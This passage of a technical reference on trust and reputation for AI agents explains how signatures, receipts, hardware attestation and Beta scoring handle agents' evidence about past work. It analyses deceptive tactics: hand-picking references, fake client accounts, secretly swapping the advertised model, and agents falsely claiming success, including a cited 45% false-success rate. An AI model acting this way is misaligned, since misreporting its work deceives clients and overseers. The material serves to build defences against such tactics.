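None of these formats has a field for who chose to show a statement, although that choice can make honest evidence misleading. Researchers studying software agents encountered this problem twenty years ago. In *FIRE*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) let an agent carry references from its earlier partners, as a job applicant does. They then developed the idea in *Certified Reputation* (2006).

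After each job, the audit agent asks its client for a signed rating and stores the favorable ones. When a purchasing agent contacts it, the audit agent sends these ratings, and the purchasing agent checks the signatures and averages the scores. Nobody has to search for former clients, and a client writes each rating only once.

This makes references quick to use. In their longer account of the model, *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006), Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 service providers and 500 customers. Customers who relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to choose reasonably well, and even then they did worse than customers who had used references for five interactions. The simulation assumed that every agent passed on ratings honestly, so the results apply to a market without fraud.

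Even when clients are honest, the subject chooses which references to show. Suppose an audit agent has completed 100 jobs, 60 of them successfully, and every client wrote an accurate reference. The agent can present ten perfect references, all genuine and independent, but so could an agent that had succeeded in only ten of 100 jobs. The purchasing agent can therefore infer only that the subject has had at least ten successes.

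If the purchasing agent instead picked ten of the 100 jobs at random, the chance that all ten were successes would be about 0.4%. Ten good references would then be strong evidence that the success rate was well above 60%.

Huynh and colleagues recognised that a rational agent would show only its best ratings, and warned that references probably overstate the agent's quality. But their formula can give the selected references more credit than the full record. Each job is rated from −1 to +1, and the consistency of a set of ratings is 1 minus half their average distance from the mean. The results below assume that successes count as +1, failures count as −1 and all the ratings are equally old.

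| Ratings shown | Estimated performance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Best 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula then multiplies consistency by a factor that approaches 1 as ratings accumulate. This favours the full record, but if ten ratings already bring the factor above about 0.52, the formula still scores the hand-picked set as more reliable, because the agent has removed every sign of disagreement.

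The subject may also influence what clients write. Because it sees each reference, it can retaliate against a client who criticises it, or treat that client better next time in the hope of a more favourable reference. Huynh and colleagues raised this possibility but left it for later work.

A purchasing agent can make it harder for another agent to pick its own references by asking for its ten most recent jobs in order, or by naming the jobs itself. Either way, it needs a list of jobs that the agent under review can't edit. The blockchain storage that Chishti and colleagues propose would stop an agent or a marketplace from deleting a bad result, but it wouldn't reveal a job that nobody submitted for checking. An agent that could decide after each job whether to request a check could therefore still select its references.

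### Why the grades don't form a single ladder

A single fixed ranking of attestation types, with self-reports at the bottom and external benchmarks at the top, does not work because even in ordinary cases, a statement of a lower-ranked type is sometimes at least as informative as one of a higher-ranked type.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two pieces of evidence about an audit agent. Last month, an independent laboratory scored it 0.9 on a benchmark of textbook bugs, checking each answer against a known list. A client who hired it to audit payment code reports that the audit went well, but the client only read the summary. The laboratory's check was more thorough, but the client's report is about the right kind of work. As with agent C, a high score on textbook bugs may not carry over to payment code.

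The client's carelessness also affects some parts of the report more than others. Even a careless client can notice that an audit arrived three days late or that the agent asked for passwords it didn't need. On those points the client is a better source than the laboratory, which never observed them. Which of the two statements ranks higher therefore depends on what the purchasing agent wants to know.

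Some pairs of statements have a clear order. An expert's review of a payment-code audit that the purchasing agent picked at random last month is better on all five questions than a client's impression of an older job that the subject picked. When one statement is better on some questions and worse on others, the relying agent has to decide how much each question matters for the task.

Some attestations can't be graded on the same scale because they support different kinds of claim. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a reference model for evidence that passes between organisations, gives each kind its own issuer, method of checking and consequence for missing evidence. An "authority attestation" comes from whoever gave the agent permission to act. If it is missing or has expired, the relying party refuses the action or treats the permission as uncertain. An "execution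 attestation" describes what happened during the job, and may come from the agent's own software, a tool it used or an outside observer. If part of it is missing, the relying party marks a gap in the history.

Even flawless proof that the software firm let an audit agent read its payment code is not evidence of how well the agent read it. The model's common format lists the issuer, evidence and current status of each attestation so that the relying party can assess them, but according to the paper, it does not "convert producer assertions into ground truth".

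Even thoroughness is hard to measure on one scale, because Chishti and colleagues define strength as both informativeness and resistance to manipulation, and these can conflict. A public test suite may examine thousands of behaviours, but a developer can tune an agent to pass it. A few unexpected questions from an expert cover much less, but the developer can't prepare the agent for them. Which check is stronger depends on how hard the developer has tried to game the suite.

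Chishti and colleagues list the measurement of strength as an open problem. They suggest starting by observing how well each kind of check holds up under repeated use, especially after agents have adapted to it. They also note that there is no standard machine-readable vocabulary for describing checks, so two marketplaces could give the same rank to very different reviews. Even if marketplaces agreed on the order, strength is only a rank, so a purchasing agent still could not tell how many scanner results equal one expert review.

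## What signatures, receipts and hardware attestation prove

A computer can check some kinds of evidence and return a definite answer, so the purchasing agent doesn't have to guess how strong that evidence is. For example, a signature is either valid or invalid, and an $800 payment either appears on a ledger or doesn't. These answers are dependable, but each covers only what was checked, and most mistakes come from treating them as proof of a claim that nobody checked.

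### Signatures

The audit agent signs its profile by running the text and a private key, a secret number that only the agent should hold, through an algorithm. Anyone can then check the signature against the text and the matching public key. If the check passes, somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, because changing one character would make the check fail.

The text may still be false. The signer may also not be the security company, since a thief could have copied the key, or the public key may never have belonged to the company. A date inside the text is no more reliable than the rest of it, because the agent can sign a "prediction" today and give it last month's date.

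Outsiders cannot check some "signed" records on their own. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes a service that records a person's approval of a risky agent action and protects each record with an HMAC, a code made and checked with the same secret key. Anyone with the key could forge an approval, so the service has to keep it private. Outsiders must ask the service whether a record is genuine, or compare the record with its fingerprint on a blockchain if the service put one there.

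### Receipts

A receipt is a signed record of something an agent did, and its value depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several formats by who signs. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent's platform signs. In ActionReceipt the agent signs, and AgentROA signs on infrastructure the operator controls. All three produce self-reports, because the signing key is on the agent's side. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign instead.

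Suppose the audit agent downloads the payment code from a code-hosting company. Under that design, the hosting company would sign a receipt showing that the agent's key requested 412 files at 2:10 a.m. The agent can't forge this receipt, and the hosting company has no stake in how the audit looks. But the receipt covers only the download. The agent could have fetched all 412 files and analysed only six, and no one else would sign a receipt for the work it did on its own server.

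Both parties to a job can also sign the same record. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft filed with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), builds on a protocol for this called TrustChain. The protocol gives each participant its own chain of records and links one party's proposal for a job to the other's agreement. The audit agent can't remove a failed job from the middle of its chain without leaving a break. This makes it harder to hand-pick references, unless the agent keeps a second chain for failed jobs.

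### Interaction Proof Records

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), titled *From Specification to Deployment* until its June revision, describes MolTrust, a trust registry for agents that has operated since March 2026. The registry's main evidence of past work is the Interaction Proof Record, which both parties sign.

The signing procedure comes from version 0.9 of MolTrust's technical specification (2026). According to MolTrust's *Publications* page, version 0.10 replaced that version in October. In the audit example, the version 0.9 procedure would work as follows.

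1. The purchasing agent writes a record with both agents' identities, the time and one of four outcomes: completed, partial, disputed or failed. It adds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying file changes. The file behind this hash repeats the outcome and can include a summary of up to 256 characters.
2. The purchasing agent signs the record and sends it to the audit agent.
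3. The audit agent checks that signature and then signs the record with the first signature included.
4. Either agent submits the record to the registry within 72 hours. The registry checks both signatures, rejects duplicates and confirms that both identities are still in good standing.

The audit agent's signature covers the purchasing agent's, so the record shows that the audit agent accepted what the purchasing agent had already signed. The registry receives only the summary's fingerprint, which can't be used on its own to check whether the two agents described a week of careful work or wrote nothing.

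If the audit agent refuses to countersign a "failed" outcome, the purchasing agent can submit a one-sided proof, normally after waiting at least five minutes. This stops the audit agent from blocking the record by staying silent. But the audit agent can also submit a one-sided proof for a record it starts itself, which is then a self-report. MolTrust's scoring model gives one-sided proofs less credit than two-sided ones.

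#### Anchoring and recomputation

MolTrust's *Three gaps closed* (2026) describes how the company timestamps records. It hashes and signs each agent output, then anchors the records in batches on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. It combines each batch using a Merkle tree. For a batch of 1,024 records, the software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, and only the root needs to go on the blockchain.

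To check one record, a third party hashes it and combines the result with ten neighbouring hashes from the tree, one for each round. If the final hash matches the root on the blockchain, the record existed in exactly that form when the root was published. The third party can also check the signatures. It needs the record, the ten hashes, the public keys and access to the blockchain, but it doesn't need MolTrust to vouch for the record.

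The result doesn't show that the record is true or that the batch includes every job. MolTrust presents anchoring as a way to stop an agent from editing a prediction once the outcome is known. An agent could still anchor two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one.

MolTrust's documents also differ on what gets anchored. *Three gaps closed* describes an anchored record of one agent's output, with one signature. The later specification describes the two-party record, but its list of anchored events (registrations, credentials, score snapshots and violations) doesn't include interaction proofs. So a purchasing agent should ask for the Merkle proof of the specific record instead of assuming that one exists.

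When Kroehl calls the protocol "recomputable", the word mainly refers to two other calculations. The first produces a signed verdict on whether an agent's permissions allow a proposed action. The second, which anyone with the published data can repeat, tests whether the network's combined evidence should count across the whole network. On the planned main network, this test requires at least 101 relying parties that pass a Sybil filter, spread over at least four independent clusters. No party may hold more than 10% of the total weight and no cluster more than 33%, and 31 days must pass without a qualified objection.

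Neither calculation repeats the audit, so if the audit agent missed a serious flaw, every third party would still recompute the same valid record of a "completed" job. MolTrust's specification explicitly doesn't require implementations to evaluate the quality of an agent's output.

#### What stays centralised

One company in Zurich runs the MolTrust registry. The company computes and signs the trust scores, maintains the list of revoked identities, recognises the firms that may verify developers' identities, and posts anchors from its own wallet. Only the company can submit a violation record. The specification lets other companies run their own registries, but a purchasing agent that queries MolTrust's registry relies on MolTrust for these decisions.

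Publishing the data only limits this power. A third party can catch MolTrust if it miscounts the relying parties in a published file, but recounting won't reveal a party that MolTrust left out of the file. Kroehl also lists parts of the design that don't exist yet, including the registry of relying parties and anchoring on several blockchains. The live system was small in April 2026, with 54 agents and 57 endorsements, and nobody had tested it with a large group of colluding agents.

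Kroehl also claims too much for dual signing, arguing that the second signature forces a forger to steal a key, which is hard, instead of inventing an identity, which is easy. That is true if the security company wants to fake a record with a particular bank, because it would have to steal the bank's key. But if any client will do, the company can generate a second key, register it as a client and sign both halves of the record. MolTrust's specification describes the requirement more accurately, as control of "two distinct signing keys". The signatures alone don't establish that there were two parties, and Kroehl relies on an analysis of endorsement patterns to catch cases where one party holds both keys.

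### Payment records

A payment record appears to solve this problem, because a fake client has to spend money. The record contains the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. Anyone can confirm that the money moved if the payment was made on a public blockchain, and for a card payment the relying agent can ask the payment company.

The two addresses may still have the same owner. Suppose the security company opens thirty client accounts and pays its own audit agent $500 from each. The ledger shows $15,000 of sales, but the company still has the money, minus transaction fees. If the jobs went through a marketplace that kept a 5% commission, the deception would cost $750. The relevant figure is the amount the company permanently loses, which can be a small fraction of the amount on the receipt.

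MolTrust charges fees of this kind. Its specification gives an example price of $5 per credential, so credentials for thirty fake clients would cost $150. In April, Kroehl put the price of a trust-score query at $0.05 and a Sybil scan at $0.10, and estimated that a campaign needing 1,000 checks would cost about $50 to $100 plus network fees. Kroehl expects such prices to deter cheap, high-volume attacks rather than a well-funded attacker. A security company hoping to win a $20,000 contract could easily afford these fees.

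Even if the $500 payment was honest, it might have been for an audit, a software licence or a refund from an earlier job, unless both parties signed a record linking it to the audit. The payment also doesn't show that the client was satisfied, because clients often pay before they learn what an audit missed. Still, a payment from a known, unrelated company is useful evidence that a job took place, and little of the feedback on deployed registries comes with even that much evidence.

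### Hardware attestation

The audit agent's log can be complete and correctly signed and still come from altered software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, calls such a log an *action evidence package*. It records what the agent did, who authorised it and the result, but every entry comes from the operator's software. If the security company promised to run an expensive audit model and switched to a cheap one, the log could still name the expensive model and carry a valid signature. Sokolov proposes linking the log to evidence from a security chip.

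The proposal uses the roles in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to make a decision. The Attester is the machine under examination, so in a reputation system it belongs to the subject's side. For the audit, the Attester would be the audit agent's server, the Relying Party would be the purchasing agent, and an outside testing company could be the Verifier. If the security company appraised the Evidence itself, the purchasing agent would again be relying on that company's word.

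When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of security chip. Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice, so their final contents depend on everything the server loaded and the order in which it was loaded.

The Verifier then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The TPM returns a *quote*, a signed statement that covers its register values, the nonce and a hash of the outcome in the agent's log. The Verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the register values with those the promised software should produce. The Verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer to vouch that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

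If everything matches, the server had loaded the promised software when the chip signed, though that software may still do poor work.

A TPM signs whatever hash the server's software gives it, including the hash of a report that someone wrote on another machine. The quote therefore shows that the promised model wrote the report only if the model is among the measured files and the measured software controls which reports reach the chip. Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the model today. Sokolov also acknowledges that hardware attestation still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and the Verifier.

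#### Attested, contested and expired

Sokolov sorts the Verifier's findings into three verdicts. Evidence is *attested* if the platform matches the operator's claim, and *contested* if the Verifier found a mismatch. It is *expired* if it is too old to describe the current state, or if something the check depends on, such as a key or a reference value, has lapsed. A separate verdict records whether the log shows that the action was authorised, shows that it was unauthorised, or contains too little to tell. The log alone would not reveal that an authorised action took place on a contested platform.

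In a small experiment, Sokolov tried to produce each platform verdict and then to attach a false outcome to a good quote.

| What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent a fresh quote from the expected software | Attested |
| Changed the measurement that stood for the model | Contested, because a register no longer matched |
| Reused an old quote when the Verifier sent a new nonce | Expired |
| Presented a different outcome with a valid quote | Rejected before any verdict, because the hash didn't match |

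The experiment ran on a software imitation of a TPM, with a simplified Verifier and a placeholder for the model file. It shows that the steps work together, but not that a real machine would resist an attack. Every log in the experiment was authorised, so Sokolov tested only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

Sokolov maps the verdicts to a draft standard, the IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), which has four tiers: Affirming, Warning, Contraindicated and None. Affirming corresponds to attested. Warning and Contraindicated both become contested, which hides the difference between a mild concern and a serious one. None means the Verifier reached no conclusion. Sokolov has no platform verdict for that case or for a quote that never arrived. A reputation system should record those cases separately, because they mean something different from a failed check.

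#### Failed checks and missing ones

Imagine 1,000 audit agents, of which 100 have secretly replaced the model they advertise. The numbers below are invented.

| Result | Honest agents | Agents with a replaced model | Share with a replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested | 351 | 1 | 0.3% |
| No quote | 540 | 90 | 14% |
| Contested | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Before seeing any evidence, the purchasing agent should put the chance of a replaced model at 10%. A missing quote raises it only to 14%, because most honest agents also lack the set-up to produce one. A contested quote raises it to 50%, because few honest agents produce one. The nine that do might have updated their software before the Verifier updated its list of expected values.

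A failed check also shows where to look, which a missing quote does not. In Sokolov's experiment, the mismatch appeared in the register that represented the model, so an investigator would know to start with the model.

The comparison would change if quotes became routine. If only nine honest agents lacked one, but 90 dishonest agents still did, an agent without a quote would have a 91% chance of running a replaced model. A missing quote would then be more suspicious than a failed check, as in Milgrom's model of sellers who can prove their quality. An expired quote falls somewhere in between, and the natural response is to send a new nonce and see whether the agent answers it.

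### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it ran a stated computation correctly without revealing all the inputs. The prover runs the computation and produces a proof. Producing the proof usually takes far more work than the computation alone. The verifier checks the proof against a description of the program, the output and a fingerprint of any hidden input. If the check passes, the program produces that output from an input with that fingerprint.

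Suppose the audit agent wants to prove its success rate without naming its clients. It publishes a fingerprint of its job list and proves that 27 of the 30 jobs on the list are marked as successes. The proof covers only the calculation, so it would still pass if the agent had left ten failures off the list or marked a failed job as a success.

Developers can apply the same method to the model itself. The security company could prove that a particular model produced the report when given a particular version of the payment code. A TPM quote doesn't prove that the model produced the report, and this proof would do so without relying on a chip's manufacturer. It still wouldn't show whether the model found every flaw.

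Running the model again is often not a substitute. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a second run on the same code may produce a different report. Sokolov explains that even fixing the random choices may not make the reports match, because parallel processors can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

MolTrust plans to use zero-knowledge proofs for its test of the network, so that outsiders could confirm the result without seeing data about the relying parties. Kroehl has designed this phase but not built it. Until then, MolTrust plans to have verifiers sign data-protection agreements and see the data directly.

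### One audit record, claim by claim

Suppose the audit agent presents this report as evidence of past work: "Our agent audited version 3.2 of a client's payment code with model M. It read all 412 files and found two serious flaws. There are no others. The client paid $800." The agent's key signed the report, and a public ledger shows a matching payment. The server also supplied a TPM quote that covers model M and the report's hash, and an outside Verifier judged it attested. The signature, payment and attestation checks all pass.

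| Part of the claim | What the evidence establishes | What remains the subject's word |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent" made the report | The agent's key signed this exact text | That nobody else had the key |
| "A client" paid $800 | $800 moved between two addresses | That the payer is a separate party and paid for this audit |
| Model M did the audit | A server with M loaded quoted the report's hash | That M wrote the report, unless the measured software guarantees it |
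| The code was version 3.2 | Nothing | All of it |
| The agent read all 412 files | Nothing | All of it |
| It found two serious flaws | Nothing | All of it, until somebody checks the two flaws |
| There are no others | Nothing | All of it |

More evidence of the same kinds would help with some rows. A signature from a client with a known identity could establish that the payer was a separate company and that the payment was for this audit. A receipt from the code-hosting company could show which version the agent downloaded and whether it downloaded every file, but not whether it read them. The measured software could keep a list of the files it passed to the model, and the quote could cover that list.

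A second auditor could quickly check the two reported flaws. That auditor would have to repeat most of the work to test the claim that there are no others, and could still miss a flaw the first auditor missed.

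## Turning a grade into a weight

To turn grades into a score, the purchasing agent needs a weight for each report and a formula for combining the reports. The simple weighted share that gave the audit agent 79% doesn't depend on how much evidence there is, so an agent with one good report and no bad ones gets 100%, the same as an agent with five hundred good reports and no bad ones.

### The Beta reputation model

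Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that also takes the amount of evidence into account. It treats an agent's quality as an unknown chance of success between 0 and 1. Before any reports arrive, every value in that range is equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Each report then makes some values more likely and others less. After *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the distribution is Beta(*r* + 1, *s* + 1), and its average is the agent's score:

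score = (1 + *r*) / (2 + *r* + *s*)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no reports scores 0.5. One good report raises the score to 0.67, and five hundred raise it to 0.998.

The counts don't have to be whole numbers, so a good report with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to *r*. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on more valuable transactions, so that an agent can't build a reputation on trivial jobs. The audit agent's weighted reports came to 6.2 good out of 7.8, so its Beta score is 7.2 divided by 9.8, or 73%. The software firm required 75% for an internal tool, a threshold the agent met under the simpler formula but now misses.

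The distribution also shows how precise the score is. An agent with 8 successes in 10 reports scores 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12, while an agent with 80 successes in 100 reports scores 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Adding up reports this way assumes that they are independent, but reports from thirty accounts with the same principal are not.

### Four rules for self-reports

Suppose the purchasing agent is comparing two audit agents. Agent A has 8 successes in 10 independent reports and no self-reports. Agent B has no independent reports but claims 1,000 successes. The purchasing agent could ignore self-reports, multiply each one by a fraction, cap their total weight, or use them only to break ties.

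| Rule for self-reports | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Count each at a weight of 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Cap their total at one observation | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Use them only to break ties | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The fraction fails badly because B's claims add up to 100 weighted successes, which gives it a score of 101 divided by 102. The score also looks very precise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, although nobody outside B's company has reported on a single job. A smaller fraction only delays the problem, because B can make more claims for free. B overtakes A once its weighted claims total more than two successes, which takes 21 claims at a weight of 0.1, 201 at 0.01 and 2,001 at 0.001.

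Jøsang and Ismail's examples show the same rise. When each report has a weight of 0.1, fifty positive reports raise the score from 0.5 to 0.86. Jøsang and Ismail also tried weighting each report by its source's reputation. Fifty positive reports still produce a score of 0.94 when each source has three good and three bad ratings.

Excluding self-reports stops the climb completely. Hood's October draft excludes an agent's statements about itself, and *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) replaces an agent's rating of itself with a statement of complete ignorance. But the rule discards honest claims along with false ones, and it leaves every agent without independent reports at exactly 0.5.

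Using self-reports to break ties never lets a claim outweigh a client's report, but it can reward exaggeration among agents without independent reports. These agents are all tied at 0.5, so if the purchasing agent chooses among them by the size of their claims, the one that exaggerates most wins, as in Prakash's routing experiments. Tie-breaking rarely matters among agents with long records, because their scores are seldom equal.

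With a cap, B gets some credit for its claims but can't get more by repeating them. This credit affects the score less as independent evidence accumulates. Self-reports capped at the weight of one observation would raise an unknown agent from 0.5 to 0.67, but A only from 0.75 to 0.77. If A had 80 successes in 100 independent reports, they would add less than 0.01.

The cap has to cover everything the system can trace to one principal. If each account had its own cap, the security company could open thirty accounts and get credit for thirty observations. A cap for each type of task has a similar weakness if the company can invent new types.

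Jøsang and Ismail's method for discounting old reports is one way to cap the total weight of self-reports. Each time a new report arrives, they multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a "forgetting factor". With a factor of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 per self-report, the total can approach the weight of one observation but never exceed it. However, each new claim also reduces the weight of older ones, so an agent could make an admission of failure count for very little by following it with a few dozen claims of success.

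### What one claimed success is worth

So far, there is no reason to choose a weight of 0.1 over 0.5 or 0.01, even if 0.1 sounds cautious. The purchasing agent can use probability theory to calculate the weight if it knows how the subject reports its failures.

Suppose an agent always claims success when it succeeds, and claims success with probability λ when it fails. A claim of success is then 1/λ times as likely after a success as after a failure, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the job succeeded by 1/λ. At λ = 0.25, even odds become four to one. At λ = 1, the odds don't change, because the agent claims success either way.

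The same assumption leads to an evidence weight. If every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one claimed success raises the agent's expected quality from 0.5 to (2 + λ) / (3 + 3λ). In the Beta model, one good report of weight *w* raises it to (1 + *w*) / (2 + *w*). The two expected qualities are equal when *w* = (1 − λ) / (1 + 2λ). This formula was calculated for this report.

| Share of failures reported as successes (λ) | Chance that the job succeeded, starting from 50% | Equivalent weight of one claim |
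|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

A weight of 0.1 thus suits an agent that disguises three out of four failures. The right weight can vary a lot. In Advani's results, agents falsely claimed success on 45% of failed airline jobs but only 3% of failed telecom jobs. If those agents also reported all their successes, a claimed success would multiply the odds by about 2 for an airline job and about 33 for a telecom job. The equivalent weights would be 0.29 and 0.92, so a single weight for all self-reports would be wrong for at least one of these settings.

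This derivation justifies the fraction rule for an agent whose λ is known. Suppose we know that B disguises each failure with probability three quarters, independently of the others. If its quality were 0.9, it would have failed about 100 of its 1,000 jobs and admitted about 25 of those failures. It has admitted none, so it probably failed very few jobs. Its expected quality is 0.996, slightly above the fraction rule's 0.99.

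The fraction rule goes wrong because it keeps assuming that B discloses a quarter of its failures, however long B's perfect record becomes. Nobody knows B's λ, and a thousand claims without one admission suggest that B never admits a failure. *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* (Muller and Schweitzer, 2013) proves a general version of this point. Every model that extends the Beta model to second-hand reports makes some assumption, stated or not, about how sources lie or how many interactions there have been.

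### When nobody knows who is honest

The following calculation, which is this reference's own, illustrates the effect of not knowing λ with two kinds of agents. 10% of agents claim success after every job, and the rest report truthfully. In both groups, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Among 1,000 agents that have each completed nine jobs, the 100 liars all report nine successes. An honest agent of random quality has a one in ten chance of succeeding nine times in a row, so about 90 of the 900 honest agents report nine successes too. Of these 190 perfect records, 100, or 53%, belong to liars. The honest agents with perfect records have an average quality of 0.91, and the liars still average 0.5, so the expected quality of an agent with a perfect record is 0.69.

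After 99 jobs, only nine honest agents still have a perfect record, but all 100 liars do. The chance that a perfect record belongs to a liar rises to 92%, and the expected quality falls to 0.54.

| Claimed successes, with no admitted failure | Chance that the agent is a liar | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.71 |
| 9 | 53% | 0.69 |
| 99 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 999 | 99% | 0.50 |

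The first few claims of success raise an agent's expected quality because most agents are honest. Each further claim makes it more likely that the record comes from a program that always prints "success" rather than from a skilled agent. Expected quality peaks at 0.71 after four or five claims, the same as the Beta score for 1.5 fully trusted successes. No perfect record of self-reports scores higher than that in this population, which supports a cap.

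*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same pattern in other kinds of evidence. In one example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test comes back positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But in 1% of all pots, the maker has added the substance that the test detects, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they came from. If every test on a pot is positive, confidence that it is British peaks after five tests and then falls back towards 50%, because the added substance becomes the more likely explanation.

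Their second example is a police line-up in which witnesses identify a suspect. If the odds of guilt start even and 1% of line-ups are biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

#### How large the cap should be

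The right cap depends on how many agents would claim success whatever happened. Repeating the calculation for other shares of liars gives these results.

| Share of liars | Claims at which expected quality peaks | Peak expected quality | Equivalent number of trusted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 0.88 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 4 or 5 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |

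A cap of one observation is therefore reasonable if somewhat more than a tenth of agents are liars. It would be too low for a company's internal agents if nearly all of them report honestly, and too high for an open registry where half the agents are liars.

The calculation assumes that liars are as good as everyone else on average, although weak agents have more reason to lie. If the liars' average quality were 0.3, the expected quality after 99 perfect self-reports would fall to 0.36, below the 0.48 expected of an agent with no record. Gunn and colleagues describe how the result for the pots similarly depends on where the contaminated pots came from. If 80% of them were British, a long run of positive tests would push the probability towards 80% instead of 50%.

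The result also depends on some agents never admitting a failure. If the dishonest 10% disguised nine out of ten failures instead of all of them, 99 perfect self-reports would give an expected quality of 0.94, because even a dishonest agent of poor quality would have admitted several failures. An open system can't count on dishonest agents admitting some failures, since a developer can make an agent always claim success with one line of code.

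Even if the calculation is right, using it as the purchasing agent's scoring formula would penalize an honest agent for reporting its sixth true success and give it a reason to stop reporting. A liar that knew the formula would stop after five claims and get the highest score. With a cap, the score levels off instead of falling, so an honest agent loses no points by continuing to report its successes.

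After nine claims, the agent is probably either honest and very good or a liar whose claims are no evidence of its quality, and a single number also can't represent both possibilities. Muller and Schweitzer proved that a report from a possibly dishonest source generally leads to a weighted sum of Beta distributions, which scaling the counts in a single Beta distribution can't reproduce. The difference matters once somebody checks one of the nine jobs. If the check shows that the job failed, the agent must be a liar in this model, and the other eight claims become worthless. A formula that stores only weighted counts would still count them.

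### Discounting evidence is different from lowering a score

When a source deserves only half as much trust, a system can halve either the evidence or the score, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

Jøsang's subjective logic expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that a statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Suppose a source holds the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that an audit agent does good work, and the purchasing agent trusts the source at 0.5. To discount the opinion, subjective logic multiplies both belief and disbelief by 0.5 and moves the rest into uncertainty, which gives (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).

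A score is the belief plus a fraction of the uncertainty. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) calls this fraction the base rate and defines it as the probability before any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, the four treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment of the opinion | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.850 |
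| Halve the number of reports behind it | 0.73, 0.09, 0.18 | 0.818 |
| Subjective-logic discount at trust 0.5 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.675 |
| Halve the score | No separate uncertainty | 0.425 |

The discount pulls the score towards 0.5, the value it would have without any evidence, while halving the score pulls it towards zero. A discounted score of 0.675 with an uncertainty of 0.55 gives the purchasing agent a reason to run a small trial, whereas a halved score of 0.425 with no uncertainty attached looks like a record of failure.

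The contrast is sharper for a bad report. Suppose a rival company rates the audit agent with the opinion (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.15. If the purchasing agent discounts that opinion at trust 0.5, the score rises to 0.325, as it should when the critic isn't reliable. Halving the score instead would lower it to 0.075, so the less the purchasing agent trusted the rival, the worse the audit agent would look.

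*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a related mistake, a "naïve" discount in which distrust of the source adds to disbelief in the message. According to the paper, discounting should generally raise uncertainty instead. This distinction between disbelief and uncertainty is still standard. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, describes discounting as weakening the evidence from a partly reliable source and increasing its uncertainty.

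#### Discount first or add first

The subjective-logic discount removes much more evidence than the trust value suggests. In the Beta model, the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) corresponds to 16 good reports and 2 bad ones. After the discount at trust 0.5, it corresponds to only 1.6 reports in total, about 9% of the original 18.

Adding more reports to the source's opinion adds little to its weight. At trust 0.5, no opinion is worth more than two observations after the discount, even if the source claims a million successes. In general, if the source has told the truth *n* times and has never been caught in a lie, its pooled opinion is worth at most *n* observations. Škorić and colleagues give a limit a quarter as large, apparently because of an error in converting uncertainty into evidence.

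This ceiling holds only if the system adds up the source's reports before it discounts them. Agent B scores 0.55 if the purchasing agent pools B's 1,000 claims into one opinion and discounts it at trust 0.1, but 0.99 if it discounts each claim separately and then adds them up.

Škorić and colleagues regard this dependence on order as a defect. In their example, Bob experiments with chocolate on Monday and Tuesday and forms an opinion each day about its medicinal qualities. Alice, who trusts Bob only partly, should reach the same conclusion whether she discounts the two opinions separately or together. Instead, her uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts them separately and 0.449 if she discounts them together. The researchers also find it counterintuitive that discounting removes almost all of a source's evidence when the source has a lot of it.

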